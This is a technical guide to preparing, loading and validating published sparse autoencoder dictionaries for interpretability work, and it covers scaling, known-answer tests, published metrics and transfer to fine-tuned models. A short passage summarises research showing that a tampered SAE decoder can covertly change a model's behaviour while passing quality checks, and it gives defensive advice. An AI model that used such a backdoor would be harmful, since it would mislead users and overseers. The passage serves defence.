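*Qwen-Scope* filtered out activations with extremely large norms, which appeared most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. The paper doesn't give a cutoff, so a user has to pick one. Ten times the median norm is a reasonable first try, as long as the user checks which tokens it removes. If these are nearly all first tokens, dropping the first token of each text is simpler.

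### Scaling and the decoder bias

The size of activations can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Publishers usually rescale the activations before training so that they can use the same training settings everywhere. The user has to apply the same scaling unless the publisher has built it into the weights.

Lieberum and colleagues divided every activation by a constant C, chosen so that the mean squared norm became 1. They also subtracted the decoder bias before encoding. During training the encoder was therefore

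f = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc(x/C − b_dec) + b_enc)

Before publishing the weights, they replaced three sets of parameters:

b_enc′ = C b_enc − C W_enc b_dec

b_dec′ = C b_dec

θ′ = C θ

With these parameters, the encoder takes the raw activation directly, without the division or the subtraction. Both matrices are unchanged. The new latent values and b_dec′ are both C times the old ones, so the decoder returns a reconstruction at the raw scale.

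In the toy dictionary, with zero biases, a threshold of 1.8 and C = 10, a raw activation of (12, 17) should be divided by 10 to give (1.2, 1.7), which activates only latent 4, at 2.08. If the user forgets to divide, the pre-activations are (12, 17, −12, 20.8), and three latents clear the threshold. The decoder then returns (24.48, 33.64), about twice the right answer. If the scaling is folded into the dictionary, the threshold becomes 18 and the raw activation can be used directly. Only latent 4 clears this threshold, at 20.8, and the reconstruction is (12.48, 16.64). If the user divides the input anyway, the largest pre-activation is 2.08, below the threshold of 18, so no latent is active.

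Incorrect input scaling is harder to notice with a TopK dictionary, because it keeps k latents whatever the size of the input, so L0 looks normal. But if the biases are nonzero, incorrect scaling changes their size relative to the input, and the encoder can pick different latents.

After folding, a latent value of 20 may be large at one layer and ordinary at another where the activations are bigger, so a cutoff chosen at one layer doesn't carry over to others.

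Llama Scope takes more care. OpenMOSS's *Models*, which documents the library by the group behind the suite, tells users to call `normalize_activations` before `encode`. What this does depends on a setting called `norm_activation`, which has four modes:

- `token-wise` rescales each activation to a norm of √d, which is 64 for Llama-3.1-8B
- `batch-wise` multiplies all activations by √d divided by their average norm in the current batch
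- `dataset-wise` does the same with an average computed once before training
- `inference` leaves the activations unchanged, because the weights already include the scaling

The library folds the dataset average into the weights on loading only if the user sets `fold_activation_scale=True`, and the default is False. The SAELens examples pass raw activations to `encode`. The same dictionary may therefore need a scaling call in one library and not in another, so the setting is worth checking before writing any code.

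The target norm also differs. Gemma Scope scaled activations to a root mean square norm of 1 during training, while OpenMOSS scales them to an average norm of √d. Scaling Llama activations by the Gemma rule for an unfolded `dataset-wise` dictionary would make the inputs about 64 times too small.

OpenAI's 2024 dictionaries need the most preprocessing per token. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of an activation vector's entries from each entry, then divide the result by its norm. For the vector (3, 1, 2, 2), the mean is 2, which leaves (1, −1, 0, 0). The norm of that is 1.41, so the encoder's input is (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0). The decoder's output is also at this scale, so to put a reconstruction back into the model, the user has to multiply it by 1.41 and add 2. This means saving the mean and norm for every token. The encoder then subtracts a bias, which the decoder adds back at the end, so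 this subtraction isn't part of the preprocessing.

Smaller releases may store the scaling with the weights. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* stores the usual matrices in each checkpoint, plus an input scale and a bias called `b_pre`. Code that loads only `W_enc` and `b_enc` misses both. BestHub's *Alibaba’s Qwen‑Scope* lists the four tensors in the Qwen-Scope files as two weight matrices and two biases, with no separate scale.

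### Conventions by publisher

"Check configuration" means that the setting should be read from the files of the individual dictionary.

| Suite | First layer | Vector at the site | Left out of training | Scaling by the user | Decoder bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0 | residual stream after the MLP block; attention before W_O; MLP after the norm | BOS, EOS, padding; in chat dictionaries, the opening of the user's turn | none (folded into the weights) | folded into the encoder bias |
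| Gemma Scope 2 | 0 | same as Gemma Scope | same basic method as Gemma Scope; evaluations also mask BOS, EOS and padding | none (folded into the weights) | folded into the encoder bias |
| Llama Scope | check configuration | residual stream, attention or MLP; check configuration for the exact vector | check configuration | `normalize_activations` in OpenMOSS's library, unless already folded | check configuration |
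| Qwen-Scope | 1 in the paper, 0 in the files | residual stream after the layer | activations with an extremely large norm, mostly first tokens | none described | stored as `b_dec`; follow the model card's code |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 Small | 0 | residual stream (layer 8 in the paper) | no exclusions described | centre each activation, then set its norm to 1 | subtracted inside the encoder |

The 0 for OpenAI is an inference from Gao and colleagues' description of layer 8 as three quarters of the way through GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. Three quarters of 12 is 9, so layer 8 should be the ninth layer, and the count must start at 0.

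### Encoding and storing

The following code uses SAELens and Transformers to run the whole procedure on one text for the running example. The strings `release` and `sae_id` identify the dictionary, which here is for the residual stream after layer 15.

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer
from sae_lens import SAE

name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
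model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, dtype=torch.bfloat16, device_map="cuda").eval()
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release=release, sae_id=sae_id, device="cuda")

captured = {}
def hook(module, args, output):
    captured["x"] = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output

handle = model.model.layers[15].register_forward_hook(hook)
batch = tok(text, return_tensors="pt").to("cuda")
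with torch.no_grad():
    model.model(**batch)               # skips the next-token scores
    x = captured["x"][0, 1:].float()   # drops BOS, converts to 32 bits
    f = sae.encode(x)                  # one row of 32,768 latents per token
handle.remove()

token, latent = f.nonzero(as_tuple=True)
value = f[token, latent]
```

`sae.decode(f)` returns the reconstruction. `SAE.load_from_disk` replaces `from_pretrained` for a dictionary stored locally. Anyone who writes the encoder by hand should check the shape of `W_enc`, because SAELens stores it as d × m and Qwen as m × d. Using the wrong layout causes an immediate shape error.

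The code runs the model in bfloat16 and converts the activations to 32 bits before encoding. bfloat16 keeps only eight significant bits, so between 128 and 256 it can represent only whole numbers. The lower precision makes little difference on average, as Lieberum and colleagues found for delta loss. But rounding can move a pre-activation across a nearby threshold, so two runs at different precisions won't agree on every latent. float16, the other common 16-bit format, is more precise but can't represent anything above 65,504, so massive activations can overflow.

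SAELens can also attach a dictionary to the model with `HookedSAETransformer`. Its method `run_with_cache_with_saes` returns the latents and the model's output in one call. By default, the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activation, and every later layer works from the reconstruction. With dictionaries at layers 10 and 20, the second would encode activations that the first has distorted. Setting `sae.use_error_term = True` on each dictionary adds the reconstruction error back, so the model runs as normal. `HookedSAETransformer` doesn't support Gemma 3, but Decode Research provides `SAETransformerBridge` for it, which is still in beta.

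The last step is to discard the latent values that are zero, and on a large corpus this has to happen after every batch. One token's 32,768 latents take 131 KB at 32 bits, so a batch of 8,192 tokens takes about 1.1 GB. Token ids and positions should go into the same file as the latents, because they are needed to look up the text on which a latent was active.

### What a million tokens cost

| For one million tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, 32,768 latents | Amount |
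|---|---|
| Activations at one site, 16 bits | 8.2 GB |
| All latents including zeros, 32 bits | 131 GB |
| 50 non-zero latents per token | 0.3 GB |
| Arithmetic for the model, all layers | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations |
| Arithmetic for the encoder | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations |

The first row is 1,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes. The 0.3 GB figure is based on six bytes for each non-zero latent, four for its index and two for its value. PyTorch's `nonzero` returns token and latent indices as 64-bit integers, so saving its output directly, with 32-bit values, would take 1 GB. One count of active latents per token (4 MB in total) can replace the token indices, and 32 bits are enough for each latent index.

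The encoder needs 2dm operations per token, counting multiplications and additions separately. That is 2 × 4,096 × 32,768, or 268 million. A forward pass through the model takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token, so the encoder adds about one sixtieth. If the model stops after layer 15, the forward pass takes about 7 billion operations and the encoder adds about one twenty-sixth.

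This ratio depends heavily on the dictionary width. Encoding with the 1,048,576-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B takes 4.8 billion operations per token, nearly as many as the model's own 5.2 billion. The ratio also rises with the number of layers encoded. With a 32,768-latent dictionary at each of Llama's 32 layers, the encoders together use more than half the compute of a forward pass, and the stored latents take up 9.6 GB.

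There is usually no reason to keep the activations once the latents are on disk. The exceptions are comparing several dictionaries at the same site, where stored activations avoid running the model again, and measuring reconstruction error, which requires the original vectors. A sample is enough to measure reconstruction error, and 10,000 activations take only 82 MB.

### Hardware

The weights of Llama-3.1-8B take 16 GB in 16-bit precision. The dictionary adds 1.1 GB at 32 bits, half of which is the decoder, which encoding doesn't use. The batch takes another 2 or 3 GB, so everything fits on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Passing `num_hidden_layers=16` when loading the model keeps only the first 16 layers and reduces its weights to about 9 GB, so a 16 GB card is enough for a site at or below layer 15. Loading the model in 4-bit precision also saves memory, but it changes the activations, so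 the results need the same checks as for any other altered model.

A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, about a third of the rated 16-bit speed of an Nvidia A100, would take about 160 seconds to run the full model on a million tokens. The encoder would add 3 seconds at that speed, or 27 seconds if it ran in 32-bit arithmetic at a tenth of the speed. For larger models, memory becomes a limit before run time does. The weights of Qwen3.5-27B take up 54 GB at 16 bits, so the model needs an 80 GB card or several smaller ones.

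A few prompts don't need a GPU, provided the machine has enough RAM for the weights. On a CPU that sustains half a trillion operations per second, a thousand tokens would take about half a minute. A million tokens would take about nine hours for the model and nine minutes for the encoder.

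## Checking a loaded dictionary before trusting it

Preparation mistakes rarely raise an error, so a newly loaded dictionary needs four acceptance tests: an inspection of the file and its configuration, a comparison with a few known latent values, a rerun of the publisher's evaluation, and controls that ought to fail. The inspection and the comparison take minutes, and if either fails, there is no reason to go further until the cause is found. The rerun takes the most compute. The controls need far less text, but they come last because they reuse the rerun's code.

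### The file

The checks start before loading because files ending in `.pt`, `.bin` or `.pkl` usually use Python's pickle format, which can run arbitrary code when loaded. The safetensors format holds only tensors and a short description of them. NumPy's `.npz`, which Gemma Scope uses, is safe as long as `allow_pickle` keeps its default value of False. Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) gives instructions for loading its twelve dictionaries from a `.pt` file. For files like these, `torch.load(path, weights_only=True)` accepts only tensors and a few basic types. If a file fails to load this way, it is better to look for a safetensors version than to set `weights_only=False`.

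Repositories on Hugging Face can change after a paper cites them. Downloading by commit hash fixes the version:

```python
from huggingface_hub import hf_hub_download
path = hf_hub_download(repo_id, filename, revision=commit_hash)
```

Recording the file's SHA-256 hash with the results lets other people confirm that they have the same file. Checking the file against a hash from the download page detects a corrupted download, but not tampering by an attacker who replaced both the file and the hash. Downloading from the publisher's repository, through a link in the paper, is safer than using a copy found by searching. Copies converted for another library may also contain conversion errors.

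Some publishers describe their own checks. For example, dams2005 reports that the exported OLMo-3-7B-Think tensors match the training checkpoint exactly, that SAELens loads them, and that a test on 256 real activations gave finite reconstructions. This is good evidence that the export worked but weak evidence of reconstruction quality, because a finite reconstruction can still be inaccurate.

### Shapes, layer, site and configuration

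For the running example, a residual stream dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B loaded with SAELens, the inspection takes a few lines:

```python
assert sae.cfg.d_in == model.config.hidden_size == 4096
assert sae.W_enc.shape == (4096, 32768)
assert sae.W_dec.shape == (32768, 4096)
print(type(sae).__name__, sae.cfg.metadata)
```

The encoder and decoder matrices have opposite layouts, so it is easy to read the wrong dimension as the number of latents. In the SAELens issue *Canonical SAEs missing matching explanations (Gemma-2-2B)*, SleepyLan printed `W_dec.shape[1]` and took the result, 2,304, for the number of latents. Neuronpedia's explanation file had about 16,384 rows, so many of its indices seemed to be out of bounds. But 2,304 is the length of an activation in Gemma 2 2B, and the number of latents is `W_dec.shape[0]`, which is 16,384.

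The printed metadata should list the right model, layer and site. The loading id is a less reliable guide to the site because it "won't always be a hook point", according to the code snippet on Google's Gemma Scope 2 page.

The sparsity rule also needs checking. For one Gemma Scope dictionary, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists the architecture as "jumprelu" and the activation function as "relu". The entries are compatible because JumpReLU is ReLU with a threshold added, but code that reads only the activation function will omit the threshold. A JumpReLU dictionary should have a threshold for each latent, and the thresholds should not all be zero.

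### A known answer from a public dashboard

Neuronpedia has a page for each latent in the dictionaries it hosts, showing texts that activated the latent and its value on each token. One test is to choose a latent that responds strongly to something specific, run one of its texts through the local code, and compare the value on the strongest token with Neuronpedia's. The source dictionary named under "Configuration" on the same page should match the local file.

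A strong activation from the local run should match the dashboard's value to within a percent or two, which allows for differences in precision. Dashboards often show only part of a longer passage, and a token's activation depends on everything before it, so pasting in the visible part can give a different value even when nothing is wrong. Entering a short sentence in the dashboard's test box avoids this problem, because the local run can then use exactly the same text.

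The kind of mismatch points to the cause:

- If all the values are wrong by roughly the same factor, the scaling is wrong.
- If the strong values match but the latent is also weakly active where the dashboard has zeros, the threshold is missing.
- If the latent is inactive and unrelated ones are active instead, the layer, the site or the dictionary is wrong.

Five latents are enough for this check. In a dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80, the average latent is active on one token in 205. The chance that five unrelated latents would each be active on the right token is about three in a trillion, even before comparing their activation values.

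The test also distinguishes dictionaries with identical specifications. Paulo and Belrose, of EleutherAI, trained SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. With 131K latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. A latent's number therefore applies only to the exact file it came from, and labels from one training run do not carry over to another.

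If a dictionary has no public dashboard, a weaker version of this test is to write the encoder by hand and compare its output with the library's `encode`. This will expose a loading error but not a wrong layer, because both encoders get the same input. Neither this test nor the dashboard version checks the decoder.

### Reproducing the published figures

L0, FVU and delta loss test the whole pipeline, including the decoder, but their values depend on the evaluation protocol. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, and left out the special tokens they had also left out of training. At 100 trillion operations per second, one pass over that text takes about two minutes for Gemma 2 2B and six for Llama-3.1-8B, and delta loss needs two passes.

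The text is harder to match because Lieberum and colleagues drew it from the data distribution used to pretrain the first Gemma models, and Google has not released that data. Delta loss varies with the kind of text, so an outsider's figures will differ somewhat even with a correct setup.

SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs, is easier to reproduce, and Neuronpedia shows its results for many dictionaries. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) ran SAEBench's core measures on 128-token contexts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. It measured loss on 409,600 tokens, and sparsity and reconstruction on 4,096,000.

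It helps to compute the loss four times on the same text:

1. with the unmodified model, which should match the published baseline
2. with each activation copied out and put back unchanged, which should give exactly the same loss
3. with the reconstruction in place of the activation
4. with zeros, or whatever the publisher used for ablation, in its place

The first two runs test the setup without the dictionary. If the baseline differs from the published one, the text, tokenisation or context length is different. If putting the real activations back changes the loss, the code that writes them into the model has a bug.

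A difference in evaluation protocol can make a working dictionary look broken, as happened with Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries. The published losses were about 3.3 for the unmodified model and 3.33 to 3.45 with reconstructions at layers 1 and 7. A commenter evaluated those two layers with separate code and found similar L0 values but a much higher loss. Bloom and the commenter considered several possible causes, including the wrong hook, padding tokens, a different corpus and the handling of the decoder bias. Logan Riggs, another researcher, eventually found that the cause was context length. Bloom had used contexts of 128 tokens, and the commenter's code used longer ones, on which reconstruction got much worse. The results agreed once the commenter cut the contexts to 128 tokens.

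In that discussion, Bloom also loaded the commenter's dictionaries and found that one had a very high L0 and poor reconstruction. Adding the decoder bias to the input corrected both problems in that dictionary but failed on others from the set. The commenter suspected that Bloom's conversion of the weights had damaged the bias. A fix like this is worth testing on a second dictionary before it is accepted.

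Differences in definition can also produce a mismatch. Some evaluation code computes FVU by dividing each token's squared error by that token's own squared distance from the mean, and then averages the ratios. For the four activations in the toy example from the first section, this gives

(0.0036/1.93 + 0.01/4.81 + 1.04/1.64 + 0/5.84) / 4 = 0.16

compared with 0.074 for the usual definition. Mean squared error has a similar ambiguity, because some code sums over the d entries of an activation and some averages over them. On Llama-3.1-8B the two results differ by a factor of 4,096.

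Counting dead latents requires a large sample. A commenter on Bloom's post counted them on 8,192 tokens, and Bloom replied that this was far too few. A latent that is active on one token in 100,000 has an 8% chance of activating in a sample of that size.

### One dictionary with real figures

The Neuronpedia page mentioned above covers a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents for the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Its token counts match the SAEBench settings described by Ahlers and colleagues, so 128-token contexts from OpenWebText are the natural choice for a rerun.

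| Measure | Published figure |
|---|---|
| L0 | 80.47 |
| Explained variance | 0.75 |
| Loss, unmodified model | 2.94 |
| Loss with the reconstruction | 3.05 |
| Loss with the activation ablated | 12.44 |
| Mean squared error per entry | 1.54 |
| Average norm of activation and reconstruction | 149 and 138 |

FVU is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and delta loss is 3.05 − 2.94 = 0.11. The page also gives a loss score of 0.99, which is the share of the loss increase from ablation that the reconstruction avoids: (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94). This score makes the dictionary look better than it is, because the ablated model it is compared with does no better than chance. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 256,000 = 12.45. A dictionary that raised the loss by 0.95, almost nine times as much as this one, would still score 0.90.

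The other figures help identify a wrong formula for explained variance. A mean squared error of 1.54 over 2,304 entries gives a squared error of about 3,550 per activation, or 16% of the squared activation norm (149²). Someone who forgets to subtract the mean activation will therefore get an explained variance of about 0.84 instead of 0.75, even if the dictionary and the captured activations are correct.

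Whether an L0 of, say, 83 is close enough depends on how much the number of active latents varies between tokens. ShayanShamsi's question on Gemma Scope's Hugging Face page, *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, lists the counts for 83 tokens of a text, using a different dictionary with an expected L0 of 68. The first token had 5,245 active latents. The other 82 had between 56 and 155, with a mean of 105 and a standard deviation of 23.

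If tokens were independent, the standard error of L0 would be 23 divided by the square root of the number of tokens. Tokens from the same passage are related, so the real error is larger. In the worst case, all tokens in a passage have the same count, and the divisor is the square root of the number of passages. The table gives two standard errors under each assumption.

| Sample | Tokens independent | Worst case |
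|---|---|---|
| 100 passages of 128 tokens | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| 3,200 passages of 128 tokens | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| 32,000 passages of 128 tokens | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Sampling noise could explain an L0 anywhere from about 76 to 85 with 100 passages, but with 3,200 passages, 83 is too far from 80.47 to be noise, and the first thing to suspect is a difference in the text. These limits assume a spread of 23, which comes from a single short text, so a user should replace it with a figure from their own data. The standard error is the standard deviation of the passage averages divided by the square root of the number of passages.

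For ShayanShamsi's 82 tokens, the standard error is 2.5 if the tokens are independent, so the gap between 105 and 68 is about 15 standard errors. Arthur Conmy of Google replied that the gap was expected. ShayanShamsi was running a chat model with a dictionary trained on the base model, and the chat model's larger activations make more latents active.

Delta loss is much noisier if the two losses come from different passages. Suppose the average loss of a 128-token passage has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 passages for each run, two standard errors of the difference come to 0.14, which is more than the delta loss of 0.11 being measured. With 3,200 passages, they come to 0.025. Running both versions of the model on the same passages removes most of this noise, because a passage that is hard to predict raises both losses. The remaining uncertainty is mostly due to rounding, since published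 losses of 3.05 and 2.94 are compatible with a delta loss anywhere between 0.10 and 0.12.

As a rule of thumb, an L0 within 5% of the published figure and a delta loss within 0.02 are close enough to proceed. For this dictionary, that means an L0 between 76 and 85 and a delta loss between 0.09 and 0.13. A match shows that the setup is right, but the publisher's L0 may still be a poor choice. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that BatchTopK SAEs with too low an L0 mix correlated features because this improves reconstruction.

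### Controls that must fail

A good result is stronger evidence if the same code gives a bad result on the wrong input. Three controls cover the common mistakes, and 100 passages are enough for each.

Encoding and reconstructing activations from the intended layer and the layers immediately before and after it can show whether the layer number is right. FVU should be lowest at the intended layer, though the gap may be modest because the residual stream changes only gradually from layer to layer, especially in large models. If a neighbouring layer has a lower FVU, the layer number is probably off by one.

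One control is to run the dictionary on activations at the wrong scale, either by leaving out the scaling if the dictionary needs it or by dividing the activations by 10 if it doesn't. L0 should change sharply in a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary. In a TopK dictionary L0 will stay at k, so FVU is the measure to check. OpenAI's 2024 dictionaries normalise every activation, which cancels any constant factor, so the control for those is to skip the normalisation entirely.

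Another check is to replace each activation with a random vector of the same norm. FVU should be far higher than on real activations, because the dictionary was not trained to reconstruct random directions. In 2,304 dimensions, even the closest of 16,384 unrelated directions has a cosine of only about 0.08 with a random vector, so it captures less than 1% of the vector's squared length. Decode Research's guide to SAELens runs `encode` on unscaled random vectors and prints the resulting L0. Those vectors have a norm of about 48, compared with 149 for real activations at that site, so the printed L0 is not comparable to the published one.

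If a control gives the same good result as the real activations, the evaluation code has a bug. For example, leaving `use_error_term` on makes delta loss zero for any dictionary, including one with random weights.

A dictionary with good FVU but poor delta loss may still be loaded correctly. *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024) compared SAE reconstructions with random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than the random vectors did. Some extra loss is therefore normal, and it suggests a loading mistake only if the published delta loss is much lower.

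### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| L0 many times too high on every token | threshold left out; activations not scaled down; decoder bias mishandled, as in Bloom's loading of another set | check the sparsity rule, then the scale, then the bias |
| L0 about 1.5 times too high | base-model dictionary on a chat model, as in ShayanShamsi's case | run the base model on the same text |
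| Thousands of latents active on the first token, normal counts afterwards | BOS included | drop BOS from the vectors but keep it in the model's input |
| Almost nothing active | activations scaled twice; wrong site with smaller activations | compare the average norm with the published one |
| L0 exactly k but FVU near or above 1 | TopK dictionary with the wrong scale or site; a transcoder loaded as an SAE | run the known-answer test |
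| Good FVU, poor delta loss | massive activations dominating FVU; reconstructions written to the wrong place; a real weakness of the dictionary | recompute FVU without BOS, then put the real activations back |
| Delta loss rising with position in the text | contexts longer than those used in training, as with Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries | cut the contexts to the training length |
| Delta loss zero in every condition | error term switched on; reconstruction never reaches the model | insert zeros, which should ruin the predictions |
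| Loss suspiciously low, with or without the dictionary | padding tokens counted | apply the padding mask |
| Labels don't match or indices are out of bounds | wrong axis of the decoder, as in SleepyLan's case; labels from another dictionary | check the shapes and the source name |

Errors confined to the first token can distort every average. ShayanShamsi's 83 counts average 167 with the first token and 105 without it. FVU is even more sensitive because it uses squared lengths. If the BOS activation is 20 times as long as the others, its squared length is 400 times theirs, and in a context of 128 tokens it makes up 400 / (400 + 127) = 76% of the total squared length. FVU then mostly measures how well the dictionary reconstructs BOS, which can make the dictionary look better or worse than it is.

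When several symptoms appear together, L0 on ordinary tokens is the best one to fix first, since FVU and delta loss both depend on which latents are active.

### Reading latents and inserting reconstructions

How much of this testing a project needs depends on how it uses the dictionary. Reading latents requires only the encoder and leaves the model's computation unchanged. For this use, the file inspection, the known-answer test and a matching L0 cover most technical problems. Checking whether the latents' labels are accurate requires a separate evaluation.

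Inserting reconstructions changes the activations that all later layers receive, so FVU and delta loss are essential checks. Even so, good scores on them don't rule out serious damage. Ahlers and colleagues inserted unmodified published dictionaries into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one layer at a time, and tested the model on HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks. The pass rate ranged from 0% to 68% depending on the layer, with a median of 20%, well below the model's pass rate without a dictionary. Yet at the three layers where they report loss scores, the same dictionaries scored between 0.96 and 0.99. Anyone inserting reconstructions should therefore also measure the model's performance on their intended task, with and without the dictionary.

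The origin of a dictionary file also matters for security when the dictionary is inserted into a model. Ahlers and colleagues found that a tampered decoder can change the model's behaviour with little effect on common quality measures. They recommend signing files, checking hashes and comparing the model's behaviour with and without the dictionary on varied prompts, but they did not test how well these defences work.

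Someone who only reads latents avoids this risk, because nothing from the decoder reaches the model. Someone who edits latents can reduce it by switching on the error term, once the evaluation is finished. If f is the original code and f′ the edited one, the model receives

x + W_dec (f′ − f)

This equals the original activation when no latent is edited, whatever the decoder contains. Editing one latent brings only that latent's decoder direction into the model, and one direction is much easier to test than the whole matrix.

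## Using a dictionary on a changed model or different text

The checks so far assume that the dictionary is applied to the same model and kind of text it was trained on. Many projects study other cases, such as a private fine-tune, a copy compressed to fit on a smaller GPU, or documents in a language that was rare in the training text. Training a new dictionary for each case is expensive, so it helps to know how much worse a published one performs and whether some further training can fix it.

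### How a dictionary fails on new activations

A dictionary can fail even on features it already has, because its thresholds suit activations of a certain size and fine-tuning can change that size. Suppose fine-tuning makes the activation (1.2, 1.7) 20% longer, to (1.44, 2.04), in the toy dictionary from the first section, with a threshold of 1.8. Latent 4 is still active, at 2.50, but latent 2 rises from 1.7 to 2.04 and now exceeds the threshold too. The reconstruction is (1.50, 4.04), and the squared error rises from 0.004 to 3.99. The chat model in the last section whose L0 was 105 instead of 68 had a milder form of the same problem. TopK with k = 1 would still pick latent 4 alone, because scaling up all the pre-activations doesn't change their order.

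Other failures involve features that the dictionary lacks. Suppose the toy activations have a third coordinate that was always zero during training. If a fine-tuned model produces (1.2, 1.7, 1.5), that activation gets the same code as (1.2, 1.7, 0), because no latent has a component in the new direction. The squared error rises by 1.5² = 2.25, but the latents show no sign of the new feature.

New text can cause this second kind of failure even when the model is unchanged. A technical term that makes up one in 100 million tokens of web text appears about 80 times in 8 billion tokens, which is probably too few to train a latent for it. In a corpus of specialist papers, the same term may appear on every page.

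### Measuring the loss on local text

A few hundred thousand tokens are enough to see whether a dictionary still works on average. The most useful test is to measure FVU for both the original model and the changed one, on both general web text and the project's own text. A rise in FVU from the original model to the changed one on web text is due to the model change, while a rise from web text to the project's text on the original model is due to the text. If FVU rises only when the changed model runs on the project's text, this suggests that fine-tuning has added something specific to that text.

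Each combination covers 409,600 tokens, in 3,200 passages of 128 tokens. Measuring delta loss takes two passes over those tokens per combination, or eight passes for all four. For Llama-3.1-8B, the eight passes take about nine minutes at 100 trillion operations per second.

Some details affect the result:

- Both models should read the same token ids. If the text includes answers written by the chat model, the base model should read those same answers.
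- Delta loss should use each model's own loss as its baseline. A chat model often predicts web text worse than its base model does, and subtracting the base model's loss would blame the dictionary for that.
- FVU should use the mean activation of the model and text being tested. It's also worth recording the squared error itself, because specialised text often has less variance. If the variance falls from 100 to 60 and the squared error from 25 to 18, FVU rises from 0.25 to 0.30 even though the reconstructions have become more accurate.

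It also helps to measure how far the activations have moved. Write x for the original model's activation on a token and x′ for the changed model's activation on the same token:

relative shift = Σ ‖x′ − x‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

A relative shift of 0.01 is small compared with an FVU of 0.25, so the dictionary's existing error is probably the bigger problem. A large shift is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the dictionary fails, because the activations may have moved along directions it already has.

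### Base-model dictionaries on chat models

The best-studied change is from a base model to its chat version. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that dictionaries trained on base models usually reconstruct chat activations faithfully, and Lieberum and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B. They sampled 1,024 responses from the chat model to prompts from the instruction data for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. They then reconstructed the residual stream on those responses with dictionaries trained on the base model and others trained on the chat model.

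The base dictionaries raised the model's loss only slightly more than the chat dictionaries did, but the gap in FVU was larger. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features and also adds some new chat-specific ones. If the new features have little effect on next-token prediction, missing them will raise FVU more than delta loss. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

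The comparison may also make the base dictionaries look better than they are. The chat dictionaries in this test were trained on pretraining documents wrapped in conversation markers, so neither kind was trained on the chat model's own answers. A dictionary trained on real conversations might have performed better than both.

On user prompts, replacing the chat model's activations with the base dictionary's reconstruction sometimes lowered the model's loss. Lieberum and colleagues attribute this to chat training, which teaches a model to write responses but not to predict what users type. Delta loss on a chat model is therefore easier to interpret on responses than on prompts.

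They also tried the obvious remedy for the threshold problem, rescaling the chat activations to the average size of the base activations. This lowered L0 but made reconstruction at a given L0 very slightly worse. Rescaling can bring L0 back towards the published figure, but on this evidence it doesn't improve the dictionary.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, made a similar comparison with a Gemma Scope dictionary for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Over 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the reconstruction added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. They conclude that the dictionary transfers. The difference of 0.023 is small, but the dictionary already substantially degraded the base model it was made for, with a delta loss about eight times that of the layer 12 dictionary examined in the last section. The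 test also used web text, where chat-specific features are less likely to appear.

Their main experiment is better evidence that individual latents keep their meaning. They picked latents in a layer 3 dictionary that were active on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these latents was active in the chat model, they set it to a negative value. Doing this with ten latents made the model fail many questions about hazardous biology that it had answered correctly. When they used the same latents as triggers but inserted the directions of random latents, the effect was much weaker and the loss rose more. The directions learned from the base model therefore still had a specific effect in the chat model. The method was imprecise, though, and harmed answers on unrelated subjects more than an existing fine-tuning method for unlearning did.

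### Why good averages can hide a missing feature

Suppose a fine-tuned model has a new feature for refusing requests. The feature is active on 0.5% of tokens, where it accounts for 20% of the squared distance from the mean. If the dictionary misses it completely, FVU rises by 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001. Even if the loss on those tokens rises by 1.0, the average loss rises by only 0.005. Both changes are well within the differences that count as a match in the last section, but the dictionary would be useless for studying refusal.

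A more direct test uses texts with and without the behaviour of interest. Let v be the difference between the mean activations on the two sets, and v̂ the same difference computed from the reconstructions. The share of the direction that the dictionary keeps is

share kept = (v · v̂) / ‖v‖²

In the toy example with a third coordinate, a feature that only adds 1.5 to that coordinate has v = (0, 0, 1.5) and v̂ = (0, 0, 0), so the share is zero. A share near 1 means the reconstruction contains the difference, though possibly spread over many latents that are hard to interpret. A few hundred texts on each side are a reasonable start. The two sets should be similar in length and subject, or v will mostly reflect differences in those.

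### Pruned models

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to make the model smaller or faster. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda, a newer method, multiplies each weight's magnitude by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products.

The choice between magnitude pruning and Wanda matters a great deal for a dictionary. Suppose an output has a weight of 0.1 on an input with a mean square of 100, and a weight of 1 on an input with a mean square of 0.01. Magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.1, which causes a mean squared change in the output of 0.1² × 100 = 1. Wanda removes the weight of 1, which causes a mean squared change of 1² × 0.01 = 0.01.

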